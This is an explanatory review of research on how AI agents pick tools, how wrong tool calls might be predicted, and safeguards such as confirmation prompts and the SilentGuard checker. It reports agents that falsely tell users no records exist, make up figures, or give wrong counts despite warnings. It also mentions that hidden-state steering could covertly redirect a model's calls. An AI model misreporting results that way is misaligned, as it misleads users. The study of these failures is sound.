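The results so far suggest that the hidden state represents tool choice along fairly orderly directions, at least for short requests. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a less orderly structure in longer tasks. Their five models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". To get a vector for discouraging a tool's use, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state at that tool's heading from the average at the "Reasoning" headings.

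Adding the vector reduced Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls on mathematics problems from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem, while its accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. Removing the vector's direction from the hidden state raised the number of calls to 2.25.

The hidden states at tool headings varied widely in their similarity to this vector, and the similarities formed two peaks. If the vector captured a consistent difference between reasoning and using a tool, these hidden states should all point away from it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarities were close to zero, which made tool steps hard to tell from reasoning steps by this measure. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that tools lack a stable direction because the model learns about them from the prompt, not from training. The two peaks could also come from differences between early and late steps in a task.

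In the 70B model, a trained classifier separated "Code" from "Reasoning" headings almost perfectly. But steering with the direction the classifier found worked less well than steering with the difference between averages, leaving 1.24 calls per problem rather than 0.24. An accurate classifier is therefore not proof that the model uses the same information to choose.

The vectors for different tools partly overlapped. Those for code and search were the most alike, and the one for asking the user differed most from both. Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of positions with the largest values in each vector and found that, of the positions in either of two tools' lists, 11–23% were in both. They describe the tools' signatures as largely distinct, but this overlap is higher than the roughly 5% expected from random selections of that size. All three vectors also start from the "Reasoning" headings,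 which would make them somewhat alike even if the tools had nothing in common.

The separate vector for asking the user suggests that the model represents asking as its own option, not just as the absence of a tool call. But making a model more likely to ask didn't improve its questions. On tasks with missing details, removing the vector that discouraged questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's calls from 3.77 to 4.20 per task, while its score for summarizing what the user wanted fell from 70.2 to 59.3. The other four models also made more calls and scored lower.

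## Predicting a wrong choice before the call is made

If an assistant had a reliable warning that it was about to call the wrong tool, it could ask the user first. Researchers have tested several possible warning signs. Some come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, and others come from its hidden state, which customers of a commercial service can't read.

| Signal | What counts as a warning | When it is available |
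|---|---|---|
| Gap | The request is almost equally similar to two tool vectors | Before the model writes anything |
| First-token margin | The two likeliest tool names have first tokens with similar probabilities | Before the model writes anything |
| Full-name margin | The two likeliest tool names have similar probabilities as a whole | After the model has scored every name on the list |
| Probability of the output | The model gave a low probability to the name or call it wrote | After the model has written it |
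| Agreement across samples | The model writes different calls when it answers the same request several times | After several attempts |
| Trained classifier | The hidden state resembles those from earlier wrong calls | After the model has written the call |

All of these are available before the software runs the tool, so even the later ones could stop an email from going out.

### The gap between the two closest tools

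The gap is the request's similarity to the closest tool vector minus its similarity to the second closest. In the earlier two-number example, the vector for `calculate` was (8, 2) and the one for `create_note` was (2, 6). A plain request for a sum, with the hidden state (7, 2), has a similarity of 0.999 to `calculate` and 0.565 to `create_note`, so the gap is 0.43. "Note down what 15 times 37 comes to" might have the hidden state (5, 4). Its similarities are 0.91 and 0.84, so the gap is only 0.07 and the model is more likely to choose the wrong tool.

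Wu and colleagues tested the gap on BFCL requests that each had one labelled tool. They measured AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong call as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Wrong calls | Gap | First-token margin | Probability of the written name | Full-name margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 495 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
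| Gemma 3 12B | 13 of 496 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61 of 455 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 469 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The gap did clearly better than the first-token margin on every model except Qwen 3 4B, where no signal worked well. The first-token margin is zero for tools whose names start with the same token, such as `get_news` and `get_stock_price`, however strongly the model prefers one of them. The full-name margin avoids this problem and did about as well as the gap, though there were too few errors to compare them precisely. On Gemma 3 12B, for example, which made 13 errors, the gap's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.90.

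The gap's main advantage over the full-name margin is speed. Computing the gap took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while scoring every name took 138 to 446 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the model took to process the prompt. But to compute the gap, a developer needs example requests for every tool, which the full-name margin doesn't require.

An AUROC of 0.76 still means many false alarms when errors are rare. If a system had held back the 30% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps, it would have caught 15 of the 20 errors, and the error rate would have fallen from 4.0% among all calls to 1.4% among those that remained. It would also have held back about 133 correct calls, or about nine for every error caught. For Qwen 3 4B, holding back a fifth of the calls by the same rule would have caught about a fifth of the errors, which is no better than choosing calls at random.

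### Output probabilities and repeated samples

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared signals from the outputs of eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They also used BFCL, but counted a call as wrong if either the tool or its arguments didn't match the reference answer. Their AUROCs therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who looked only at the choice of tool.

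There are several ways to turn the probabilities of a call's tokens into one score. Suppose a call has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one with a probability of 0.6, perhaps where the tool's name begins. The product of these probabilities is 0.49, the minimum is 0.6, and the geometric mean is 0.97, which almost hides the doubtful token.

On the 200 requests where the model had to choose among several tools, the product of the probabilities had the highest average AUROC across the eight models, 0.76. The average probability reached 0.74 and the lowest single probability 0.71. Sampling ten more calls from the model and measuring how much they varied gave 0.73, and asking the model whether its call was correct gave 0.67. The margin of error for a single model was typically about ±0.07, so the order of these methods is uncertain. Still, the product also came first when the researchers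 combined all four types of task, with 0.76 compared with 0.72 for sampling.

Sampling takes ten times as much computation and didn't help, probably because the samples tend to repeat the same mistake. The models gave tokens in function calls an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for tokens in answers to general-knowledge questions. In one wrong call, Qwen2.5-7B added a year that the tool had no field for, and all its other attempts contained the same error, differing only in details such as the type of quotation mark. When a suitable tool was available, sampling roughly matched the product of the token probabilities if the researchers drew 30 samples or made the output more random, and also ignored differences in the order of the arguments.

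The signals also helped predict wrong calls when the only available tool was unsuitable. When the researchers mixed such calls with ordinary single-tool requests, the product had an AUROC of 0.81.

Declining to run the 30% of calls with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on requests that needed several calls and came with unnecessary tools. Out of every 100 calls, the system would have withheld about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones. The researchers scored these calls with a version of the product that skips tokens required only by the format.

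### A classifier trained on earlier calls

In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to recognize wrong calls. They gave three open models requests for calculations about money, health, shopping and similar topics, and compared each call with one reference answer. The network's input combined the model's last-layer hidden state at the start of the tool's name, its average over the arguments and its value at the closing bracket.

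| Model | Calls that were wrong | Wrong calls caught | Warnings that were correct | Accuracy | Accuracy with no warnings at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen 7B | 17% | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

The last column shows the accuracy of a system that assumes every call is right. The classifier was more accurate than that on two models and less accurate on Qwen 7B, where about two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. That many false alarms could still be acceptable for payments, where a missed error does far more harm than a needless check.

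Healy and colleagues also compared the classifier with two methods that check whether three sampled calls agree. Both methods were more accurate, at 94–95%, but they report that the classifier caught more errors on all three models. That claim is based on figures averaged over right and wrong calls. The classifier caught 53% of the wrong calls on GPT-OSS-20B and 61% on Llama 3.1 8B, while sampling caught 79% and 73%. The classifier caught more only on Qwen 7B, with 62% compared with about 45%.

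Even this comparison is doubtful, because the researchers may have tested sampling and the classifier on different sets of calls. The accuracy reported for sampling on Llama is possible only if about 24% of the calls were wrong, but 43% of the calls in the classifier's test data were wrong. The researchers' sampling results are also much better than those of Ye and colleagues, and neither paper explains why.

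According to the abstract, the classifier detects wrong arguments and unsuitable tools especially well, but the paper gives no separate results for these errors. The requests were calculations with one expected call each, so many of the errors may have been wrong numbers rather than wrong tools.

### From a ranking to a decision

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks calls by their risk of being wrong. That is enough for a developer whose staff can review 10% of calls, because the system can send them the riskiest tenth. But the ask-or-act rule compares the probability that a particular call is right with a threshold, so it needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 90% of calls scored 0.9 are right.

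A score can rank calls well without being calibrated. Squaring every probability leaves the order of the calls, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but it turns 0.96 into 0.92. If a wrong call wastes 20 times as much time as a question, the threshold for making a call is 0.95, so the assistant would make the call with the original score but ask the user with the squared one. Ye and colleagues describe the reverse case, a model that is right half the time and scores every call 0.5. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right calls from wrong ones.

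The gap isn't a probability, so a developer would have to check how often earlier calls with a similar gap were right. Wu and colleagues set no threshold because they had too few errors. In their results for Gemma 3 4B, the tenth of calls with the smallest gaps contained five errors, the next tenth two and the one after that eight, which gives error rates of about 10%, 4% and 16%. If the assistant asked the user whenever fewer than 95% of similar earlier calls were right, it would ask about calls in the first and third groups but not the second, even though the second group's gaps lie between those of the other two. A larger test would probably show a smoother pattern.

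Ye and colleagues' measure of variation between samples isn't a probability. The scores they computed from the token probabilities of a single call are probabilities, but some are poorly calibrated. The average token probability was far too high as an estimate of the chance that a call was correct, and the product was usually too low. The lowest token probability was the best calibrated, although it ranked calls slightly less well than the product. Counting only the tokens where a different choice would change the call's meaning reduced the calibration error from 0.147 to 0.091 for the product and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the lowest probability.

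Developers can also correct a score by matching it to past success rates, but the correction may not hold throughout a longer task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions with a search tool and state at every step how likely it was to reach the right answer. The stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 12.5 percentage points on average, and their AUROC was only 0.59. They were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth.

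A single correction for all steps reduced the average error to 2.8 points but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. An agent that used the corrected probabilities would still ask too rarely late in a task. Newer models may have the same difficulty. When Lin and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its stated probabilities were less accurate than a simple estimate based on the number of steps so far. Both tests concern the final answer, so they don't show how well either model can judge its choice of tool.

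Another approach is to keep every option that is still plausible and ask the user to choose if more than one remains. KnowNo, a method for robots, does this. It uses past requests with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the options scoring above it include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15 and the scores for the Apple request are 0.4 for the share price, 0.3 for the news, 0.2 for the note and 0.1 for the search. The first three score above the cutoff, so the assistant asks the user which they want.

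The 90% is an average over all requests, and it holds only if new requests resemble the past ones. The method also doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do, so it would trigger a question about two harmless lookups as readily as one about sending or deleting an email.

### Replacing the model's choice

A system could also skip the clarifying question and replace the model's chosen tool with the one the readout predicts. In the airline test, Wu and colleagues did this whenever the two tools differed and the arguments were compatible. With the replacement, each of the five models completed between six fewer and one more of the 20 tasks (−30 to +5 percentage points), with the largest drops on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 8B.

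The researchers then tried four layers on Gemma 3 4B, and the best one gave a gain of 10 points, which is only two tasks. Picking the best of four results also makes a chance gain more likely.

The result is weak evidence about the gap's value as a warning, because the system replaced the model's choice however small the gap was. On ordinary BFCL requests, the instruction-tuned models chose the right tool more often than the readout did, so the readout's tool was likely to be a poor substitute. A better test, which nobody has reported, would have the assistant ask the user when the gap is small and otherwise keep its choice.

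### Requests with several acceptable tools

None of these studies tested its signals on ambiguous requests that several tools could reasonably serve. Wu and colleagues used their six ambiguous requests only for steering. The tests of warning signals on tool calls all compared the model's call with a reference answer, so they show how well a signal predicts that the call will differ from that answer, but not whether it can detect that the user might have meant something else.

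A model's uncertainty about which tool to call can differ in either direction from the ambiguity of the request. If a model has learned that requests to keep track of a company usually call for a share price, it may choose `get_stock_price` with a probability of 0.98, even though the user could have wanted a note. The wrong choice would then not be predictable from the probability, and ten samples would probably all agree. The gap between the top two tools' scores might also be large if the example requests for the share-price tool used similar wording.

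Equivalent tools cause the opposite problem, false alarms. On Gemma 3 4B, the vectors for `get_weather` and `fetch_weather` are almost identical, so the gap for any weather request is bound to be small. If the model has no preference, each name gets a probability of about 0.5 and repeated samples are split between them. A system relying on any of these signals would then ask the user a pointless question. A developer could avoid this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent tools before applying a threshold, but would first have to work out which tools are equivalent.

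Ambiguity can also violate an assumption behind an uncertainty measure. In *Tools in the Loop*, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025) combine a model's uncertainty with that of the tool it calls. To make the calculation practical, they assume that the request contains everything the model needs to write the call, and leave out the uncertainty about the call itself. The Apple request doesn't meet that assumption, because the user hasn't said what kind of tracking they want.

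Researchers could test each signal directly on the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* by computing it for the clear and ambiguous versions of a request and checking whether it gives a stronger warning on the ambiguous one. They would also need to include cases with equivalent tools, where the signal should give no warning. To measure how often a warning prevents a real mistake, they would need to know what each user wanted and pair the same ambiguous request with several different intended answers.

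## Wrong tool calls that go unnoticed

If no warning stops a wrong call, a person or a program could still catch it from the call or its result. The call alone often doesn't reveal the mistake, because a model writes arguments that fit whichever tool it has named. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B from the share-price tool to the search tool, the model responded to "What is Apple stock price?" with a search call for "Apple stock price". Nothing about that call looks wrong, and the search might have found the price.

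Other switches had stranger results:

| Request | Steered toward | Model | Arguments the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set alarm for 7am." | Directions | Gemma 3 4B | From "current location" to "nearest hospital" |
| "Set alarm for 7am." | Directions | Qwen 3 4B | From "home" to "work" |
| "Set alarm for 7am." | Share price | Gemma 3 4B | "AAPL" |
| "Set alarm for 7am." | Share price | Llama 3.1 8B | "ALRM" |
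| "Translate hello to French." | Music | Gemma 3 4B | The song "hello" |
| "Convert 100 USD to EUR." | Alarm | Qwen 3 4B | 08:00, with the message "Convert 100 USD to EUR." |

The researchers chose these examples to show how the arguments change, so the examples don't indicate how often this happens. The models made something up, such as the hospital, when the request contained nothing the new tool could use. If the request had a usable word, they reused it, and the call looked more natural. An ambiguous request usually has such a word. For example, "Apple" works as a search term, a news topic or the subject of a note.

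### What a format check can catch

The arguments also fit without steering. In Wu and colleagues' earlier test, naming the target tool in the prompt gave similar results on the same 30 pairs of tools. The table shows how often the arguments matched the tool's fields.

| Model | Model's own choice | Target name written into the prompt | Steering | Target name written in, fields relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
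| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 60% | 27% | 23% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 53% | 43% | 30% |

On Llama, the difference between the two methods disappeared when the researchers counted only the 23 pairs where steering had changed the tool's name. The arguments therefore seem to follow from the name, regardless of how it was produced. For the last column, the researchers replaced field names with labels such as `p1` and `p2`, and the models rarely used the new labels correctly. Familiar field names help a model fill in a tool's arguments, even when it has chosen the wrong tool.

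A format check, which compares a call with the tool's declared fields, would have rejected 30% of Gemma's calls with the substituted name, 73% of Qwen's and 47% of Llama's. But it would also have rejected 13%, 40% and 10%, respectively, of the calls to tools the models had chosen themselves, so a format error is only a rough sign of a wrong choice. OpenAI's "strict" setting would remove that sign, because calls to the wrong tool would also match that tool's declared fields.

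Some software also repairs malformed calls. According to *better models worse tools*, a developer's blog post, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code accepts alternative parameter names, converts values to the expected type and removes unknown fields. These repairs prevent needless errors, but if a model called the wrong tool and included a field that only the right tool has, removing that field could let the call run and hide the mistake.

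A format check works best when the tools need different information. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes connecting it to both GitHub and the note-taking app Obsidian, which each offered a tool called `get_file_contents`. Cursor sent a call meant for Obsidian to GitHub. The mistake was exposed because the call didn't include the file's owner, which GitHub requires and Obsidian doesn't. However, the cause was a name clash in the software, so the report isn't evidence that a model misread a request.

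### When the result looks plausible

The agent can also notice a mistake when it reads the result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how well six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families do this on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL. Each trial introduced one fault. Some faults produced an error message, such as a timeout or a notice that the tool was unavailable. In other trials, the tool returned a false value in the usual format, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing.

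| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

As the last row shows, agents sometimes reported a problem even when the call had succeeded. If they would have reported one in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials even without the wrong value, then the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining trials. A language model classified the agents' reactions using only what they wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The model's classifications agreed with a human reader's in 86% of 92 trials.

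In Kraishan's experiment, the agents called the right tools but received corrupted results. A corrupted value may contradict information the agent already has, such as the size of a car's fuel tank. If a user wants a reminder about Apple and the model fetches the share price, the price is correct and is the kind of result the call should return. Agents would probably detect this kind of mistake less often than a corrupted value, although the experiment didn't test it. A wrong call should be easier to detect if the user asks for an alarm and the tool returns directions to a hospital.

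Versions of the models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no better at completing the task. The drop in noticing was clearest for Qwen.

Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 59.6% of the wrong values with this instruction and 60.6% without it. The instruction seems even less likely to help when a model chooses the wrong tool, since a model that misread the request will expect the wrong result.

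Checking what the agent changed wouldn't reveal most of these faults either. When a value was corrupted, the files, bookings and other records ended up the same as in a normal run 60.4% of the time. Two normal runs matched each other only slightly more often, 63.3% of the time, so the fault made little difference to the records. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads affects what it tells the user, not what it does. The same is true of an unwanted lookup.

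### Failures inside the tool

An agent can choose the right tool and still give the user a wrong answer. The different kinds of failure can look alike in a log, but different checks reveal them:

| What went wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of tool | The model fetches a share price for a user who wanted a reminder | Asking what the user meant |
| The value of an argument | The model searches for used cars when the user asked for certified ones | Comparing the call with the request |
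| How the tool handled the call | The tool ignores a filter and counts too many records | Sending the tool related queries |
| What the tool contains | The tool leaves out data that its website shows | Comparing the tool with the website |

Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, looked mainly for the last two kinds. They audited ToolUniverse, a system that connects agents to scientific databases. An agent reaches each database through a wrapper, code that presents the database's programming interface (API) to the model as a set of tools. They had a language model search the documentation for possible gaps, tested those gaps with an agent, and checked 198 test cases for 15 databases by hand.

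Of the 91 confirmed failures, 52 came from the API and 25 from the wrapper. Missing data was the most common problem, with 38 cases. For example, the API for a database of antimicrobial peptides leaves out estimates of each peptide's activity that the website shows. Another database's search returns similar matches instead of exact ones, and in one test it couldn't distinguish a molecule from its modified form.

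The audit provides little evidence about how well agents choose tools, because the test requests named the database to use. The researchers also deliberately tested problems they suspected, so the total depends on which problems they chose and doesn't measure how often silent failures occur in normal use.

Commercial services have similar problems. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent altered requests to services from 27 companies. One service for finding professional contacts returned 28,417 people when the seniority field was `vp` and none when it was `vice_president`, with no error either time. When they wrote a range of company sizes with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the filter and returned 160,884 people.

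Whether an unacceptable value produced an error depended mostly on how the service stated its rules. When a program could check the rule, for instance against a list of allowed values, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When only the description stated the rule, the service failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and disclose this as a competing interest.

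Twelve models were then given ordinary tasks and allowed to use the results. In 94 runs, the model ended up with an empty result because it had used a term the service didn't recognize. It tried another term in 11 of these runs and never found the records. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

One of the researchers' findings involves a wrong field value, which is similar to a wrong choice of tool. A car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", but the field also accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts. The search returned 21 plausible cars and no error. The researchers' automatic test couldn't detect the mistake because it had no information about what the user wanted.

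Across the tests of this kind, putting the full list of accepted values into the tool's definition reduced the number of calls in which the models weakened the request from 23 of 179 to 0 of 176. Developers who merge several tools into one with an "action" parameter should therefore list every action in the definition, although the list can't show what an ambiguous request means.

### Overlapping tools in use

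Agents increasingly get their tools from several developers who don't coordinate names or functions. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a post from September 2025, gives an example based on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent assigns work to others. With a GitHub server added, the system can handle any task involving git (software for tracking changes to code) through the command line, GitHub's website or the new server. It has to choose among the three at every step.

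For many git tasks, any of the three would work, so the choice affects speed more than the result. Overlap can still lower performance. In their talk *Tool-space Interference*, Easterbrook and Payne use the title term for cases where adding a reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse at its task. The talk draws on an analysis of 1,470 MCP servers.

*MCP Server Sprawl* (2026), a blog post that appears to draw on the same analysis, reports 775 clashes between tool names. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` appeared on 11 each. Exact name matching misses tools with similar purposes but different names, such as `find_customer` and `lookup_contact`.

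These counts show the potential for confusion but not how often it occurs. If a user has connected only one of the 32 servers with a `search` tool, the names don't clash. The developer Imoto points out in an online discussion that the problem arises only when one agent combines tools from several servers. Even then, two tools with the same name may not both fit the same request, for example if one searches a user's notes and the other searches a shop.

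Anthropic's *advanced tool use* lists wrong tool selection and incorrect parameters as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The first might send a private message and the second an announcement to a whole team. Anthropic gives no rate for these failures and doesn't separate wrong calls that caused an error from those that ran normally.

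*The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation that doesn't fit such failures well. Its measure compares how often a list of tools includes a suitable one with how often a random list of the same length would. In the paper's example, an agent has 58 tools, four of them suitable. If the prompt includes all 58, both lists are certain to contain a suitable tool, so the measure is close to zero. That is a good argument for shortening the list, but the measure doesn't predict which tool the model will call. A model that picked one tool at random would choose a suitable one only 7% of the time, so a good model could do much better than chance.

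Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* attributes wrong tool calls to ambiguous tool descriptions. It advises developers to explain both what each tool does and when to use it. For the two notification tools, a sentence such as "Use this only when the user names a channel" could prevent many mistakes.

A wrong choice can also leave part of a job undone. Microsoft (2026) describes a developer's assistant with three sets of instructions that all apply to the word "deploy". The model might follow all three, follow the wrong one, or follow one and treat the others as done. In the last case, the user could see a successful deployment and not realize a step was missing. The example illustrates a possible failure and doesn't measure how often it happens.

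None of these surveys, guides and audits measures how often wrong tool calls go unnoticed in real use. Success rates don't measure this either, because a model sometimes succeeds by guessing. Counting messages such as "No, I meant the news" would miss every mistake the user didn't notice. A company could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of users what they had wanted soon after each call and comparing their answers with the tool that ran. It would also have to exclude choices between equivalent tools.

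### Making a wrong choice visible

The easiest safeguard is for the assistant to state its assumption. An application can also show which tool ran, so users can see it even if the model leaves it out of its reply. A plain description such as "Saved a note: follow Apple" is more useful than the tool name `create_note`, which many users won't understand.

Both approaches work only if someone reads the message. If every lookup comes with a notice, users may start to ignore the notices, including the one about an email. Actions that can't be undone also need a check before they run.

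A confirmation prompt provides that check. Unlike a clarifying question, it doesn't depend on the model noticing the ambiguity, because the software can require one for every call to a particular tool. Suppose a share q of the calls are wrong, users catch a share r of the wrong ones when they see the prompt, a wrong call has a loss of L and each prompt has a cost of c. The prompt is worth showing when

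r × q × L > c

If 10% of emails are wrong and a wrong email does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary confirmation prompt, each prompt prevents an average of 2 units of harm and causes 1, provided users catch every mistake. If users approve most prompts without reading them and catch only 40% of the mistakes, each prompt prevents only 0.8 units and does more harm than good. In both cases, nine out of ten prompts interrupt a correct call.

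The wording of a confirmation prompt affects how many mistakes users catch. In the earlier example, a user asked an assistant to follow up with a client about tomorrow's meeting and wanted the meeting moved. "Allow this action?" wouldn't reveal the problem, but "Send the client a reminder about tomorrow's meeting?" probably would, because it states what the assistant is about to do.

An undo option limits the damage from a wrong tool call without interrupting correct ones. For example, an assistant can archive an email instead of deleting it, or wait a minute before sending one. But users can only undo mistakes they notice in time, so undo works best with a clear message such as "Archived the email from Dana. Undo?" It helps little when a job runs unattended overnight, because nobody will see the message until morning.

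Permission checks can also help. If a user has allowed the assistant to write drafts but not send them, the software can block a call to `send_email` however confident the model is. Wu and colleagues note that independent permission checks remain relevant even when someone alters the model's hidden state, since an operator who can do this could redirect a call without any sign of it in the reply. But permission checks can't catch a wrong choice between two allowed tools, such as one for share prices and one for news.

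### Checking the result

Automatic checks can catch some failures that neither the model nor the user would notice. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) presents one such checker, SilentGuard. It runs in the harness, the code that carries out an agent's tool calls, and sends extra queries to check whether the results are consistent.

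Suppose a medical catalogue contains 120 samples from women, 30 of them from the liver, and an agent queries it for the number of liver samples from women. SilentGuard also queries it for the number of samples from women that aren't from the liver, and for the total from women. The first two counts should add up to the third, in this case 30 + 90 = 120. If the catalogue ignores the liver filter, the first two queries both return 120. These add up to 240, so SilentGuard detects that at least one filter hasn't worked.

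The researchers tested seven open models on tasks where the service returned a wrong count without an error:

| Safeguard | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| The model gets a warning | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The model gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

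SilentGuard prevented wrong answers mostly by having the agent give no answer. In 95.8% of the tests with a fault, the agent replied that the count couldn't be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. For a medical count, no answer is usually better than a wrong one, but the user still has to find the number elsewhere. SilentGuard is also weaker against faults it wasn't designed for. It reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% on six new types of fault, tested without a model.

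The models often gave the wrong count despite the warning. Newer models did this too, but to different degrees. A warning reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 62.3% to 53.9% on GPT-5.6 Terra. With SilentGuard, both models gave wrong answers in at most 0.2% of cases. This suggests that a system with a warning signal for wrong tool choices shouldn't just pass the warning to the model. The software could instead hold the call and ask the user, although this study didn't test that.

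SilentGuard checks whether a tool answered the call it received, but not whether the model should have made that call. It would pass an accurate share price even if the user had wanted a reminder.

Checking a tool call by repeating it can also do harm if the tool takes an action. Dip and colleagues tested a simple safeguard that sent every call twice. It repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. Developers who use repeated calls as a check should therefore limit them to lookups.
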